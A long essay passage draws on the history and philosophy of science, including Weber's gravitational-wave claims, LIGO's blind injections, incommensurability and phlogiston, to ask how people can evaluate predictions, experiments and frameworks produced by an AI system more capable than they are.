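In 1818 the French physicist Augustin Fresnel entered a prize competition with a theory that light consists of waves. Siméon Poisson, one of the judges, thought that light consists of particles. He worked out that if Fresnel was right, there should be a bright spot in the middle of the shadow of a small round disc, which he thought was absurd. François Arago, another judge, did the experiment and found the spot.

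This was strong evidence for Fresnel's theory, because nobody had built the theory to fit the spot and the rival theory gave no reason to expect it. But Fresnel also thought the waves were vibrations in an invisible substance, the ether, which physicists later abandoned. Poisson's calculation used only how waves add up and cancel out, and would have given the same spot whatever the waves were made of. The successful prediction therefore supported the mathematics of waves but gave little evidence that the ether existed.

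An AI system's explanation may have played no part in its predictions. The BrainBench models chose between abstracts without explaining their choices. If someone had then asked one of them why it preferred a particular result, it might have written a fluent paragraph about brain regions, but the models' 81.4% accuracy would not have been evidence for that explanation.

Contests can test some of what a system reports about itself. In 2024, CASP entrants had to pick the most accurate of about 8,000 models of each protein. AlphaFold 2's own accuracy estimates were the best guide. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models chosen using these estimates were typically about 0.02 worse than the best available, compared with about 0.05 for the best independent methods. A judge therefore has good reason to take AlphaFold's confidence estimates seriously for proteins of this sort, even if she doesn't know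 how it produces them.

She could test an explanation in a similar way, by giving it to people who cannot consult the system, asking them to predict new cases, and seeing whether they do better than people who don't have the explanation. Poisson derived the bright spot from Fresnel's theory without believing the theory, so the people in this test would not have to accept the explanation either. They would have to learn enough to use it, which might take a long time if its concepts were new.

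An explanation that passes a blind prediction contest can still be false. Sailors can find their position by treating the stars as points on a great sphere that turns around the Earth once a day. No such sphere exists, but the calculations are accurate enough for navigation. A sailor who also used the sphere to work out how far away the stars are would get the wrong answer.

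## How do we know that an experiment on a novel claim has worked?

Outcome checks and prediction contests work only if the judge can tell what the outcome was. Anyone can see whether a patient lies still under ether or where a hurricane comes ashore. But a new effect may show up only as a change in an instrument's readings, and somebody has to decide whether the instrument was working. If only the producer understands the instrument, the judge may need the producer's concepts to read the result.

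### How theory affects observation

In 1906 the French physicist Pierre Duhem described a visitor to a laboratory who finds a man watching a spot of light move along a scale. The visitor asks what he is doing, and the man says he is measuring the electrical resistance of a coil. Both can see the spot, but the visitor would have to learn a good deal of physics to know why its position gives the resistance.

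In 1958 the American philosopher Norwood Russell Hanson went further. He imagined the astronomers Tycho Brahe and Johannes Kepler watching the dawn together. Brahe, who thought the sun moves around the Earth, sees the sun rise, while Kepler sees the Earth turn until the sun comes into view. Hanson called seeing "theory-laden", and philosophers now use the term for three separate claims.

Theory guides what people look for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998) gives the example of a detector that physicists designed to record a particle collision only if it produced a muon, a heavy relative of the electron. Neutral currents, which theorists had predicted, produce no muon, so the detector would have missed them all. The experimenters changed the design only after hearing how much neutral currents mattered to theory.

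Another claim is that theory shapes what people perceive. In a psychology experiment, people who were briefly shown a black four of hearts reported seeing an ordinary card. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory and Observation in Science* (2009) also describes how Arthur Worthington, who began studying the splashes of falling drops in 1875, drew them as perfectly symmetrical. When he switched to photography in 1894, he was shocked to find that they were irregular. But he then found irregular splashes among his old drawings that he had dismissed as accidents, so at least part of his mistake was in what he chose to count.

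The philosopher Jerry Fodor replied to Hanson in 1984 that perception is partly insulated from belief. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because one has arrowheads at its ends and the other has arrow tails. They still look unequal to someone who has just measured them. If beliefs controlled perception, the illusion would disappear. Fodor concluded that people with rival theories can see much the same thing, which seems right for simple observations such as the position of a spot of light.

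However, this doesn't help Duhem's visitor, because the remaining claim is that people need theory to interpret an instrument. Woodward (1989) thinks disputes over whether a phenomenon is real are only occasionally about errors of perception, and more often about whether the effect came from the instrument.

An experiment can rely on a theory without being circular. Kosso (1998), in *Observation*, points out that the theory behind an observation may be independent of the theory under test. A doctor who reads a mercury thermometer assumes that mercury expands as it warms, but the reading doesn't depend on any theory of what causes fevers. Even someone who assumes the theory under test can get a result that contradicts it. Robert Millikan expected electric charge to come in equal units when he designed his oil-drop experiments, but he could have found that it did not. The reasoning becomes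 circular when the only reason to trust an instrument is that it gives the result the theory predicts.

### Weber's bars

General relativity predicts that gravitational waves stretch and squeeze whatever they pass through. In the 1960s Joseph Weber of the University of Maryland tried to detect them with aluminium cylinders weighing about a ton and a half. The National Academies compare such a cylinder to a tuning fork because it would keep ringing after a wave had passed. Sensors on the cylinder turned its vibrations into an electrical signal.

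Heat also makes a bar vibrate all the time, so Weber looked for moments when one bar in Maryland and another about 1,000 kilometres away, at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, both crossed a threshold. To estimate how often this would happen by chance, his group shifted one record in time relative to the other and counted again. If there were more coincidences without the shift than with it, that suggested something had reached both bars at the same time. *Weber Reports 1660-Hz Gravitational* (Physics Today, 1969) gives a count of 17 significant coincidences in three months.

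According to Franklin's *Gravity Waves and Neutrinos* (2010), this was about 1,000 times more than calculations from general relativity predicted. Several groups built their own detectors, and six reported finding nothing.

The sociologist Harry Collins, who began interviewing these physicists in 1972, argued that the six reports alone could not settle the matter. A good detector is one that gives the right result, but the right result depends on whether detectable waves are reaching the Earth, and people need a good detector to find that out. In *Gravitational waves and scientific realism*, Collins (2018) calls this circle the experimenter's regress. He argues that experimenting takes skills that nobody can fully write down, so the only reliable way to tell whether someone has done an experiment properly is to look at the result.

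This problem doesn't arise when everyone knows what success looks like. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Experiment in Physics* repeats Collins's example of a physicist who struggled to build copies of a type of laser. Once a copy could vaporise concrete, nobody doubted that it worked.

Weber could blame each failure on the people who reported it. In a letter printed in Physics Today's *Detection of gravity waves challenged*, he complained that a detector built by Richard Garwin's group at IBM had only a tenth the mass of his own smallest one, and that Garwin had overlooked the importance of controlling its temperature. Other physicists also criticized the replications. Franklin and Collins, in a 2016 paper, note Collins's observation that only one of the six escaped criticism.

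Suppose a physicist thinks there is an even chance that Weber's waves exist and, separately, an even chance that a rival's detector could find them. If the detector finds nothing, the chance that the waves exist falls to one in three, and so does the chance that the detector works. If six such detectors find nothing, the chance that the waves exist falls to 1 in 65, as long as the detectors would fail for unrelated reasons. But a physicist who starts out 99% sure of the waves, and gives each rival detector only a 10% chance of working, can still be 98% sure after six failures. His arithmetic is correct, so critics have to change his mind about the detectors.

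### Franklin's reply

Allan Franklin, a physicist and philosopher at the University of Colorado, argues that the critics had good reasons to trust their detectors over Weber's. The critics put pulses of known energy into their bars and detected them. Weber could not detect such pulses, and neither could the critics when they used his method of analysis. If the man in the example accepted that these tests gave each rival detector a 95% chance of working, two failures to find waves would lower his confidence from 99% to about 20%.

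The critics also checked each other's analysis by exchanging data and computer programs. Weber thought his method was better at finding pulses longer than his critics expected. They applied his method to their data and still found nothing. One of them, Ronald Drever, searched specifically for longer pulses and found none.

Weber's analysis contained known errors. His group's program worked through the data in blocks of 1,000 intervals, each a tenth of a second long. When one bar crossed the threshold in the first or last interval of a block, the program wrongly matched this with the other bar's next crossing. Garwin wrote in a letter to Physics Today that this mistake had created nearly all the coincidences on a four-day tape. Weber replied that after his group corrected the program, the tape still showed about eight events a day.

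Another error is easier to judge. Weber had reported at meetings an excess of coincidences between one of his bars and a detector in Rochester, New York. But one laboratory had recorded the time in Eastern Daylight Time and the other in Greenwich Mean Time, so the vibrations counted as coincident were four hours apart.

Garwin's colleague James Levine showed how such an excess could arise. He divided two streams of random numbers into 40 segments, tried three thresholds for each stream, and in each segment kept whichever of the nine combinations gave the most coincidences. This produced an excess of about six standard deviations, which would look overwhelming to anyone who did not know how he had chosen the thresholds. Weber denied having chosen his thresholds this way.

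A judge could follow the last two points without knowing any general relativity or having a view about gravitational waves. A method that finds matches between records taken four hours apart, or in random numbers, can produce matches whether or not the waves exist. The regress therefore doesn't protect Weber's evidence from this kind of criticism.

Franklin acknowledges that the physicists followed no formal rule in rejecting Weber's claim, but calls their decision reasonable. Some of the later history fits Collins's account better. In 1976 Weber's group published data in which the excess persisted across a wide range of thresholds, and Franklin himself says that nobody thought the data worth answering.

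### Does an artificial signal count?

Collins replies to Franklin that accepting a calibration signal is itself a judgement. The critics used an electrostatic force to shake their bars, and someone had to decide that a bar would respond to a gravitational wave in the same way. Collins argues in *Changing Order* (1985) that Weber could have defended his claim for longer if he had rejected that assumption.

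Weber had already suggested a reason to refuse. In 1970 he speculated that the metal might store energy that a gravitational wave could release, which would make a bar more sensitive than anyone had calculated. Drever's group tested this by putting pulses too weak to detect into their own bar for two months, but none became detectable. They also sent in stronger pulses in groups of five. If the bar had been releasing stored energy, the first pulse in each group should have gained the most, but they saw no significant difference.

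A determined defender could still say that only a real wave releases the energy. Weber published a new theory of his detectors in 1984, and Collins says the theory seems to rule out other artificial signals as well.

Collins is right that no calibration can force a person to give up a claim, but each way of keeping it requires further assumptions. Weber's defender would have to assume that gravitational waves release energy that artificial pulses do not, and that they do so in Weber's bars but not in the others. These assumptions had no independent support. Collins denies ever having said that the critics were irrational, and by 2016 he and Franklin described their remaining differences as ordinary ones between historians.

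Franklin also considers the case atypical, since in most experiments it is clear that the calibration signal resembles the real one. That may be true of physics as a whole, but it is less reassuring for superhuman work, because people are least able to say what a suitable calibration signal would be when a claim rests on a concept that nobody else has.

### LIGO's fake signal

Before anyone had detected a gravitational wave, LIGO's managers tested whether physicists could recognise one. They let a few members of the collaboration secretly add fake signals to the data. Those members kept a record of the fakes in a sealed envelope, so they knew the right answer even though nobody knew what real signals would arrive.

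The searchers failed one early test. *Search for Gravitational Waves from Compact Binary Coalescence in LIGO and Virgo* (2010) reports that someone injected a signal while the ground was shaking at one of the sites. The searchers' rules excluded data from such periods, so the signal never reached their final list of candidates.

They did better with a signal that appeared on 16 September 2010. The people in on the secret had moved the mirrors of LIGO and Virgo, a detector in Italy, to imitate a passing wave. Analysts estimated that noise would produce such a coincidence only once in 7,000 years. According to LIGO, the collaborations wrote a paper and voted unanimously that the evidence was good enough to announce. On 14 March 2011 they opened the envelope and learned that the signal was fake.

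But they had identified the source as two black holes, when the signal was meant to represent a black hole and a neutron star, and they had placed it in the wrong part of the sky. Within hours they traced both mistakes to bugs in old software that the injection team had used. Once they accounted for the bugs, their analysis gave the right answers.

This broke an important part of the regress. Physicists could now tell a good search from a bad one without first agreeing on whether gravitational waves were reaching the Earth. But they still had to assume that a real wave would move the mirrors the way the injection team had, and that it would have roughly the shape physicists had calculated from general relativity. Collins adds that even with a fake signal, the analysts had to agree on assumptions and procedures that no calculation could prove.

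On 14 September 2015 LIGO recorded a strong signal at its two sites, about seven thousandths of a second apart. A LIGO technical note says that many, if not all, of the scientists who knew about it assumed it was another test. But nobody had authorised one, and Evans (2015) told colleagues that they had not even known how to inject a signal at the time. The team also considered tampering, including false data files and hidden hardware. Collins, who had watched earlier claims collapse for four decades, decided within three days that this one was real. He expects physicists to judge future detectors partly by whether they find such waves, so detectors and results will still be judged by each other, but this no longer causes much trouble.

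The physicists used general relativity to interpret the signal, but they also ran two tests that could have produced evidence against it. They subtracted the best-fitting signal from the data and checked whether only noise remained. They also estimated the masses of the black holes once from the low frequencies and once from the high frequencies, and compared the results.

Even after an experiment rules out noise, its result may have a cause other than the one claimed. Fong, Cannon and colleagues (2026), in *GW070605*, searched old LIGO data with a modern program and found what looked like two neutron stars merging in June 2007. Noise would produce such a convincing signal less than once in a billion years. They then found an undocumented fake signal with a matching time and properties in the channel that pushes one of the mirrors. They could explain the signal only because they knew where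 in the instrument to look.

### The same dots in two microscopes

LIGO's two sites use the same kind of detector, so a mistake about how it works could affect both. The philosopher Ian Hacking described a stronger form of agreement, between instruments that work in different ways. Small dots called dense bodies appear in some blood cells under an electron microscope. The same pattern appears under a fluorescence microscope, which detects light given off by a dye. Hacking argued that it would be a preposterous coincidence if two such different processes produced the same pattern of dots that weren't really there.

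Suppose two microscopes image the same sample, and both images show dots in the same five of 100 squares. If each microscope scattered five false dots among the squares at random, the images would match about once in 75 million attempts. People can therefore tell that the match is unlikely to be a coincidence without knowing what the dots are. They do need to know enough about the microscopes to tell that the two work differently. Even then, something that happened to the sample beforehand, such as damage during preparation, could put the same dots in both images.

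Gravitational-wave astronomers got this kind of evidence on 17 August 2017. LIGO and Virgo recorded a signal from two merging neutron stars, and about two seconds later a satellite detected a burst of gamma rays. Within half a day, telescopes found a new point of light in a galaxy in the right part of the sky. Weber had no comparable evidence, because his critics had mostly built other versions of his bar detector.

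### When only the AI can explain the instrument

Suppose an AI system claims that a certain crystal emits an unknown form of radiation. Only the system's own theory predicts the radiation, and only a detector the system designed can measure it. A judge who builds the detector and finds nothing is in a worse position than Weber's critics were. They understood how his bars worked, but if the AI tells her she built the detector badly, she can't tell whether this is an excuse.

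She can ask the AI to specify in advance what a working detector must do. It might have to recover heat or magnetic fields of known strength, as people could require of a detector Urania had designed. If the AI accepts this test and her detector passes, the AI can't easily blame the detector afterwards. If it says that no known signal resembles the new radiation, calibration can't help her, and she should ask for more evidence of other kinds.

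She can also run a control without understanding the instrument. In the 1920s Hans Pettersson's laboratory in Vienna reported that certain elements gave off particles under bombardment. Ernest Rutherford's laboratory in Cambridge could not confirm this. Pettersson's assistants counted faint flashes on a screen. James Chadwick, one of Rutherford's colleagues, visited Vienna and secretly alternated between normal conditions and a setup in which no particles could reach the screen. The assistants reported flashes at nearly the same rate in both.

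The judge could swap the crystal for a dummy at random, as the colour-blind judge swapped the balls. A long run of correct readings would show that the detector responds to some difference between the crystal and the dummy, though the difference might be warmth or ordinary radioactivity.

An independent instrument would help her rule these out, but two detectors that the AI describes as different may share a flaw she can't recognise. She would do better to ask for a version of the effect strong enough to show up on an instrument that people already understand, even a much less sensitive one.

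Ideally, the AI would use the effect to do something anyone can see. In 2012 physicists at Fermilab used a beam of neutrinos to send the word "neutrino" to a detector about a kilometre away, through 240 metres of earth. Someone who had never heard of neutrinos could have chosen the word to send and checked that it arrived. She would have to rule out a cable or radio carrying it, but she already understands how those work.

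This isn't possible for every real effect. Nobody can produce gravitational waves strong enough to carry a message, so physicists had to wait for a signal from colliding black holes. A demonstration also doesn't settle what explains the effect. If the AI sent a message with its crystal, people who disagree about what makes a theory good could agree that the message arrived but still reject the AI's account of what carried it.

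## Can work from a new framework be judged from the old one?

When Isaac Newton published his theory of gravity in 1687, followers of René Descartes could see that it gave accurate paths for the planets. Many rejected it anyway because it did not explain how one body could pull another across empty space, and they thought any theory of motion had to explain that. They disagreed with Newton about what a theory of motion should do, so better measurements of the planets would not have persuaded them.

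In 1962 Thomas Kuhn, an American historian and philosopher of science, and Paul Feyerabend, an Austrian philosopher, each described such rival theories as incommensurable. They took the word from geometry, where the side and diagonal of a square are incommensurable because no unit of length fits into both a whole number of times. Anyone can still see that the diagonal is longer, and Kuhn later stressed that scientists can compare incommensurable theories too. If an AI system worked in a framework of its own, a judge would need to know which comparisons she could still make.

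### Standards, meanings and kinds

Kuhn originally used the term "incommensurability" for several differences at once. One is that scientists on either side of a revolution may have different standards, as Newton and the Cartesians did. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories*, Kuhn thought that Newton's success led scientists to reject the cause of gravity as a legitimate question until general relativity offered an answer. So scientists who adopt a new framework can drop a problem that people in the old one considered essential.

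Scientists may also mean different things by the same words. When an Aristotelian said that a ball fell down, he meant that it moved toward its natural place, while a Newtonian meant that gravity pulled it toward the centre of the Earth. Feyerabend concluded that incommensurable theories are "deductively disjoint", meaning that neither can be deduced from the other and their predictions can never strictly contradict each other, even if they look like opposites. In *Commensurability, Comparability, Communicability*, Kuhn recalled that he had used the term "incommensurable" more broadly than Feyerabend but had made less sweeping claims about incommensurability.

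Feyerabend's conclusion seems to imply that no experiment could decide between such theories, but he denied this. His example was the jittery movement of tiny grains in water, known as Brownian motion. In 1905 Albert Einstein assumed that molecules were striking the grains from all sides and calculated how far they should wander. If x is a grain's displacement along one line after time t, then

average of x² = 2Dt,

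where D depends on the grain and the liquid. In four times as long, a grain should typically wander twice as far. Jean Perrin's measurements in Paris agreed with Einstein's calculations, and in 1909 the chemist Wilhelm Ostwald, who had long argued against atoms, accepted that they exist. Anyone could measure how far the grains moved, whatever they thought heat was.

Botanists had watched grains jitter since the 1820s without treating the motion as an important test of any theory. Feyerabend concluded that people may need a rival theory to find the evidence against their own. A judge might therefore fully understand a decisive result once she has it, but only someone with the new framework would have known to look for it.

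Theories can also differ in how they classify things. Ptolemy's astronomy counted the sun as a planet but not the Earth, and Copernicus's counted the Earth but not the sun. Kuhn came to think this difference in classification was the most important one.

### Kuhn's narrower version

In his later work, Kuhn proposed the no-overlap principle, under which two kinds in the same scheme may not share members unless one includes the other. For example, dogs are mammals, but no dog is a cat. An astronomer therefore can't just add Copernicus's planets to Ptolemy's list. The sun would be both a planet and the star that planets orbit, and the two kinds obey different laws. "Planets orbit the sun" makes no sense in Ptolemy's vocabulary, where the sun is one of the planets.

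Kuhn's *Dubbing and Redubbing* gives a chemical example. To a chemist in 1750, water was essentially a liquid, and ice and steam were different substances. The modern term H₂O covers all three. A modern chemist can refer to the 1750 chemist's water as "liquid H₂O", but this doesn't convey the rest of the older classification, in which solid, liquid and gas were basic chemical divisions. Chemists could not have moved water, ice and steam into one category while keeping those divisions everywhere else, so they had to change a whole group of terms together.

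On this account, incommensurability is local. It affects clusters of terms that people have to learn together, such as "force", "mass" and "weight" in Newton's mechanics, while most of the vocabulary stays the same. *Kuhn's Changing Concept of Incommensurability* (1993) concludes that this later idea has little in common with the original. McDowell (2025) argues instead that Kuhn had always meant something local and was developing the idea, not weakening it. Either way, the local version is easier to defend, and it leaves a judge better able to assess the work, since she and the producer would still share most of their words.

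### Phlogiston and oxygen

For much of the eighteenth century, chemists explained burning with a substance called phlogiston. They thought that wood and metals contained it and released it when burned. A metal heated in air lost its phlogiston and became a powder called a calx. A candle in a sealed jar went out because the air could absorb no more phlogiston.

In 1774 the English chemist Joseph Priestley heated the red calx of mercury and collected a gas in which a candle burned brilliantly. He decided the gas was ordinary air without its phlogiston, so it could absorb a great deal of phlogiston, and named it "dephlogisticated air". Antoine Lavoisier in Paris came to think the gas, which he called oxygen, was a distinct substance that combines with a metal to form the calx.

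No single modern term translates every use of "phlogiston". When a metal turns into a calx, "loses phlogiston" can be replaced with "gains oxygen". But some chemists also identified phlogiston with the inflammable gas that metals give off in acid, which is hydrogen.

The philosopher Philip Kitcher proposed working out separately what each use of a term from a rejected theory refers to. When Priestley reported that he had breathed "dephlogisticated air" and that his chest felt light afterwards, the term referred to oxygen, because that was what he had breathed. But the term referred to nothing when he defined it as air with the phlogiston removed, because phlogiston does not exist. A modern reader can therefore accept many of Priestley's reports while rejecting his theory.

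Critics reply that there is no principled way to sort all the uses. If Priestley wrote that dephlogisticated air keeps a candle burning because it absorbs phlogiston, he could have been talking about the gas in his jar or about something that fits his theory. This is a fair objection to Kitcher's proposal as a complete account of what Priestley meant, but it doesn't affect the clear cases. The greater difficulty for a judge is that Kitcher used modern chemistry to sort Priestley's words. A judge of superhuman work would be in Priestley's position, because some of her own terms might refer to nothing and she could not yet tell which.

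A chemist who believed in phlogiston could still weigh things. If 100 grams of mercury turn completely into red calx, the calx weighs about 108 grams. Heating it more strongly gives back 100 grams of mercury and about 8 grams of gas. Interpreting an instrument can require a theory, as Duhem's visitor to the laboratory found, but chemists on both sides already knew how to use a balance.

The weights fitted Lavoisier's theory easily, since the metal had gained 8 grams of oxygen. They were harder to explain for chemists who thought the metal had lost phlogiston. Some suggested that phlogiston makes bodies lighter. Henry Cavendish thought that the phlogiston stayed in the metal and combined with dephlogisticated air to form water, while Richard Kirwan thought that it formed what we now call carbon dioxide. So a chemist could accept the weights without accepting Lavoisier's theory, but he had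 to add something to his own theory to explain them.

According to *The Hidden History of Phlogiston*, Kitcher grants that neither theory clearly fitted the evidence better at first, but argues that the phlogiston theories could not account for new evidence from the 1780s, especially about weights. Most chemists who changed sides did so between about 1785 and 1795.

The two camps also managed to argue in detail. Kirwan published a defence of phlogiston in 1787. Marie-Anne Lavoisier translated it into French, and her husband and his colleagues added a rebuttal to each part. Kirwan then printed their rebuttals, with his replies, in a second English edition. In 1791 he gave up phlogiston. He could hardly have done all this without understanding what his opponents meant.

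One reason they could argue so well may be that the older theory was partly right. Ladyman (2011), in *Structural realism versus standard scientific realism*, argues that phlogiston theory correctly described some of the world's causal structure. For example, chemists who believed in phlogiston already recognised that burning a candle and turning a metal into calx were the same kind of process. An AI system's framework might overlap with ours in a similar way, but the overlap might not include the part that a judge needs.

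### Values that guide without deciding

Even when two camps understand each other and accept the same measurements, they may choose different theories. Kuhn, in *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice*, lists five qualities that scientists of every camp want:

- **Accuracy:** the theory's consequences agree with existing experiments and observations.
- **Consistency:** the theory contradicts neither itself nor other accepted theories.
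- **Scope:** it explains much more than it was first designed to explain.
- **Simplicity:** it brings order to phenomena that would otherwise seem unrelated.
- **Fruitfulness:** it leads to new phenomena, or to unnoticed connections between known ones.

Each criterion for comparing theories is imprecise. Astronomers judging whether Copernicus's system was simpler than Ptolemy's could compare the work needed to predict a planet's position, which was about the same for both. They could also compare the number of circles needed to explain roughly why planets sometimes seem to move backwards. By that measure Copernicus's system was simpler, because it needed one circle per planet where Ptolemy's needed two.

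The values also conflict. Ptolemy's system was more consistent with the physics of the time, which required a stationary Earth to explain why stones fall and how water pumps work. Neither system was more accurate until Johannes Kepler revised Copernicus's, more than sixty years after Copernicus died. Kuhn points out that Kepler would never have made those improvements if he had not already preferred the theory for other reasons. A judge who looked only at accuracy in 1543 would have had no reason to support the work that later made the theory accurate.

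Accuracy alone may not decide between two theories, because each can be accurate about different facts. Lavoisier's theory explained the weights measured in chemical reactions, but only the phlogiston theory explained why metals resemble each other much more than their ores do, which it attributed to the phlogiston in all metals. Chemists had to decide which success mattered more, and Kuhn thought they could disagree about that without anyone breaking a rule.

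*Objectivity, ambiguity and theory choice* discusses a stronger claim by the philosopher Samir Okasha, that values like these cannot determine a choice at all. Suppose a judge ranks three theories by three values:

| | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | A | B | C |
| Simplicity | B | C | A |
| Scope | C | A | B |

When someone compares three theories on three values, theory A may beat B on two of the values, B may beat C on two, and C may beat A on two. If she goes by the majority, she prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, so she has no favourite. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for combining rankings of three or more options can meet a short list of reasonable conditions, and Okasha applied this result to choosing between theories.

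Arrow's theorem covers rules that use only rankings. It doesn't apply if the judge can say how much more accurate A is than B, and how much simplicity she would give up for the extra accuracy. But people disagree about these trade-offs, so Kuhn is still right in his weaker claim that the values narrow the choice but reasonable people may differ.

Kuhn's answer was to trust the collective judgement of scientists with the right training. This is sensible when hundreds of chemists can learn both theories and argue about them for ten years. But if only AI systems have mastered a framework, only they have the right training to judge it. A thousand copies of one system might all agree that its framework is fruitful, but their agreement would provide little more evidence than a single opinion.

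### Could a framework be wholly beyond us?

Some philosophers thought Kuhn and Feyerabend had exaggerated the problem. Donald Davidson argued in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974) that the idea of a language we could not translate at all makes no sense.

Davidson's argument starts from how people interpret each other. To work out what a speaker means, a listener needs to know what he believes, but she normally learns what he believes from what he says. She can get started only by assuming that he is right about most things. Suppose two friends watch a ketch, a two-masted sailing boat, and one of them admires the "yawl", a slightly different kind. If he has good eyesight and a clear view, he probably just uses the word differently. Interpretation always relies on such agreement, so listeners who could find none would have no reason to think the other party was saying anything.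 Davidson accepts that translation can fail in places, because the surrounding agreement lets people see what has failed.

Davidson also pointed out that Kuhn described old theories in modern English, which seems to show that he could translate them. Kuhn answered that learning a language is different from translating it. He thought that with enough imagination and effort, anyone could learn to understand whatever another language can express. As a graduate student in the 1940s, he had found parts of Aristotle's physics absurd. They made sense once he realised that the word translated as "motion" also covered growth and other kinds of change. He had no single English word for this idea, but he could learn it and teach it to his readers.

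This seems the better account of the historical cases. It is also consistent with Davidson's main point, since Kuhn could not have learned Aristotle's vocabulary without agreeing with him about many stones, animals and plants.

Neither argument guarantees that people could learn every framework an AI system might use. In 1986 Thomas Nagel imagined a community of people who never develop beyond the mental age of nine. They can talk about many things, but none of them can understand general relativity. One of them might argue, as Davidson did, that the idea of concepts beyond their reach makes no sense, and he would be wrong. Davidson's argument makes it unlikely that an AI system that can talk to us would be unintelligible on every subject, but a judge could still be unable to follow the one part of its work that matters.

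A judge might ask a second AI system to interpret the work. Davidson considers a similar case, in which people understand Saturnian and a Saturnian claims to translate Plutonian, which no human can follow. He asks how anyone would know that the Saturnian was really translating. They would have only his word for it, and they might have misunderstood even that. The same problem arises with a chain of AI systems in which each explains the work of a slightly stronger one. The judge has to check the final explanation against something outside the chain, such as a prediction she can test.

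### Counting solved problems

The American philosopher Larry Laudan proposed comparing frameworks by the problems they solve. As *In Praise of Truth and Substantive Rationality* summarises his theory, science aims to solve problems about the world and difficulties within theories, and a theory is more effective if it solves more problems and more important ones. Laudan also subtracted the problems that a theory creates or fails to solve.

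Judging work from a new framework doesn't require translating all of it into the old one. Chemists who accepted phlogiston and chemists who accepted oxygen both wanted to know why a metal gains weight when it turns into a calx, and they could state that question without mentioning either theory. Laudan also thought that people could judge each framework by its own standards and then compare the results.

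The method works best for problems that both frameworks recognise, but frameworks can differ about how important a problem is, or whether it is a problem at all. Chemists who followed Lavoisier largely stopped asking why metals are alike. Physicists found a good answer only in the twentieth century, when they explained metals by electrons that move freely through them. A judge who counted only the problems that Lavoisier's followers recognised would have missed this loss.

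Giving a framework credit for solving problems that arise only within it is even riskier. An AI system could define a thousand new quantities, ask how they are related, and answer every question correctly. It would have an excellent record by its own standards, but the quantities might be useless.

### When no human holds the framework

A judge can start with questions she could already ask under the old framework. Suppose an AI system develops a theory of materials that has no place for atoms or chemical bonds. An engineer can ask the system which alloy will survive ten years in seawater and compare its answers with those of ordinary metallurgy. She can also list what ordinary metallurgy explains and ask what replaces each explanation in the new theory. This would reveal lost explanations that the system might omit as unimportant, such as why metals resemble one another.

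A judge who wants to assess the theory itself should be wary of a version in familiar terms. A chemist in 1780 who read "dephlogisticated air" wherever Lavoisier meant oxygen would have agreed with much of what he read, but been baffled to learn that metals contain no phlogiston. He would have done better to learn Lavoisier's terms as a group and keep them apart from his own. A judge who knows both sets of terms can also use her old framework to check the new one, which helps protect her from believing whatever the producer teaches. Some concepts may take her a long time to learn.

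Agreement on examples would not prove that a judge had learned the same concepts as the producer. Kuhn imagines two students of Newton's mechanics. One learns what mass is from how bodies accelerate under a force, the other from how strongly gravity attracts them. They agree about every ordinary case. If astronomers then find that the moon's orbit doesn't fit the theory, the first student is willing to change the law of gravity but treats "force equals mass times acceleration" as part of what "mass" means. The second student does the reverse. A judge might likewise agree with an AI system for years and discover the difference only when something unexpected happened.

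Some questions exist only in the new framework, and a judge who knows only the old one can't tell what their answers are worth. If someone had told Priestley that tin has ten stable isotopes (forms of an element whose atoms differ in mass), he could not have said whether this was a great discovery or trivial. Frederick Soddy introduced the idea of isotopes in 1913. By the end of the 1940s, people had used it to make nuclear weapons and to date ancient wood, and Priestley could have seen the importance of both. So the value of a new question may eventually show in results that outsiders care about, but a judge who has to decide at the start won't have those results yet.

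History is an uncertain guide because both sides of every scientific revolution were human. Lavoisier and Priestley had similar senses and similar laboratories, and Lavoisier had learned the phlogiston theory before he attacked it. An AI system trained on human writing would also know the old framework, so people should find it easier to learn from the system. A system that learned only by playing against itself, as AlphaZero did, might have much less in common with people.

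The historical record also leaves out any framework that people were unable to learn, and even the successful ones took a long time to win acceptance. Chemists took about twenty years to adopt Lavoisier's theory, and Priestley still rejected it when he died in 1804. Copernicus published in 1543, but most astronomers did not accept that the Earth moves until well into the following century. In the meantime, people could keep using the old theory at little risk. Someone who must decide within weeks whether to act on an AI system's work can't wait for a new generation of scientists to grow up with its ideas.

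## Do standards stated in human concepts capture what matters?

In 1928 General Motors asked the chemist Thomas Midgley for a refrigerant that was neither poisonous nor flammable. His team soon made a chlorofluorocarbon, or CFC, and a guinea pig breathed it without harm. In 1930 Midgley demonstrated both properties to an audience of chemists by inhaling a lungful of the gas and blowing out a candle with it.

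CFCs would still pass these tests today. They did their damage by a route that nobody had listed. Almost nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down, so they drift up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits off their chlorine atoms. Each atom then destroys ozone (O₃) in a cycle:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The reaction leaves the chlorine unchanged, so a single atom can destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules. A thinner ozone layer lets more ultraviolet light reach the ground, where it causes skin cancer. CFCs were safe to breathe because they were stable, and that stability also let them reach the ozone layer.

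Physicists had known about the ozone layer since 1913, but nobody had connected it with the CFCs used in refrigerators. In 1973 the chemist James Lovelock, who had found a CFC in the air all over the Atlantic, wrote that such compounds presented "no conceivable hazard". The following year, Molina and Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy ozone.

Formal proofs, outcome checks and prediction contests all compare work with a stated standard, so any of them can fail in this way. But engineers in 1930 knew what skin cancer was and would have cared about causing it. They lacked only the chemistry that linked it to their product. A standard can also fail because a better theory no longer includes the things the standard refers to, or because people have not yet recognised a kind of harm.

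### Goals that lose their terms

An ontology is the set of things and properties that a mind or model uses to represent the world. If the judge states her standard in one ontology and the producer works in another, someone has to translate between them.

Suppose engineers build a machine to make as much diamond as possible. They define diamond as carbon atoms that are each bonded to four others, and the machine's model of the world has atoms and bonds as basic objects. The machine then learns quantum physics and adopts a better model without these basic objects, in which bonding is a matter of degree that depends on how electrons spread between nuclei. If the machine searches the new model for the objects in its definition, it finds none. It might conclude that diamonds are impossible, or it might settle on whatever pattern best fits the old definition, which could be something people wouldn't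 recognise as diamond.

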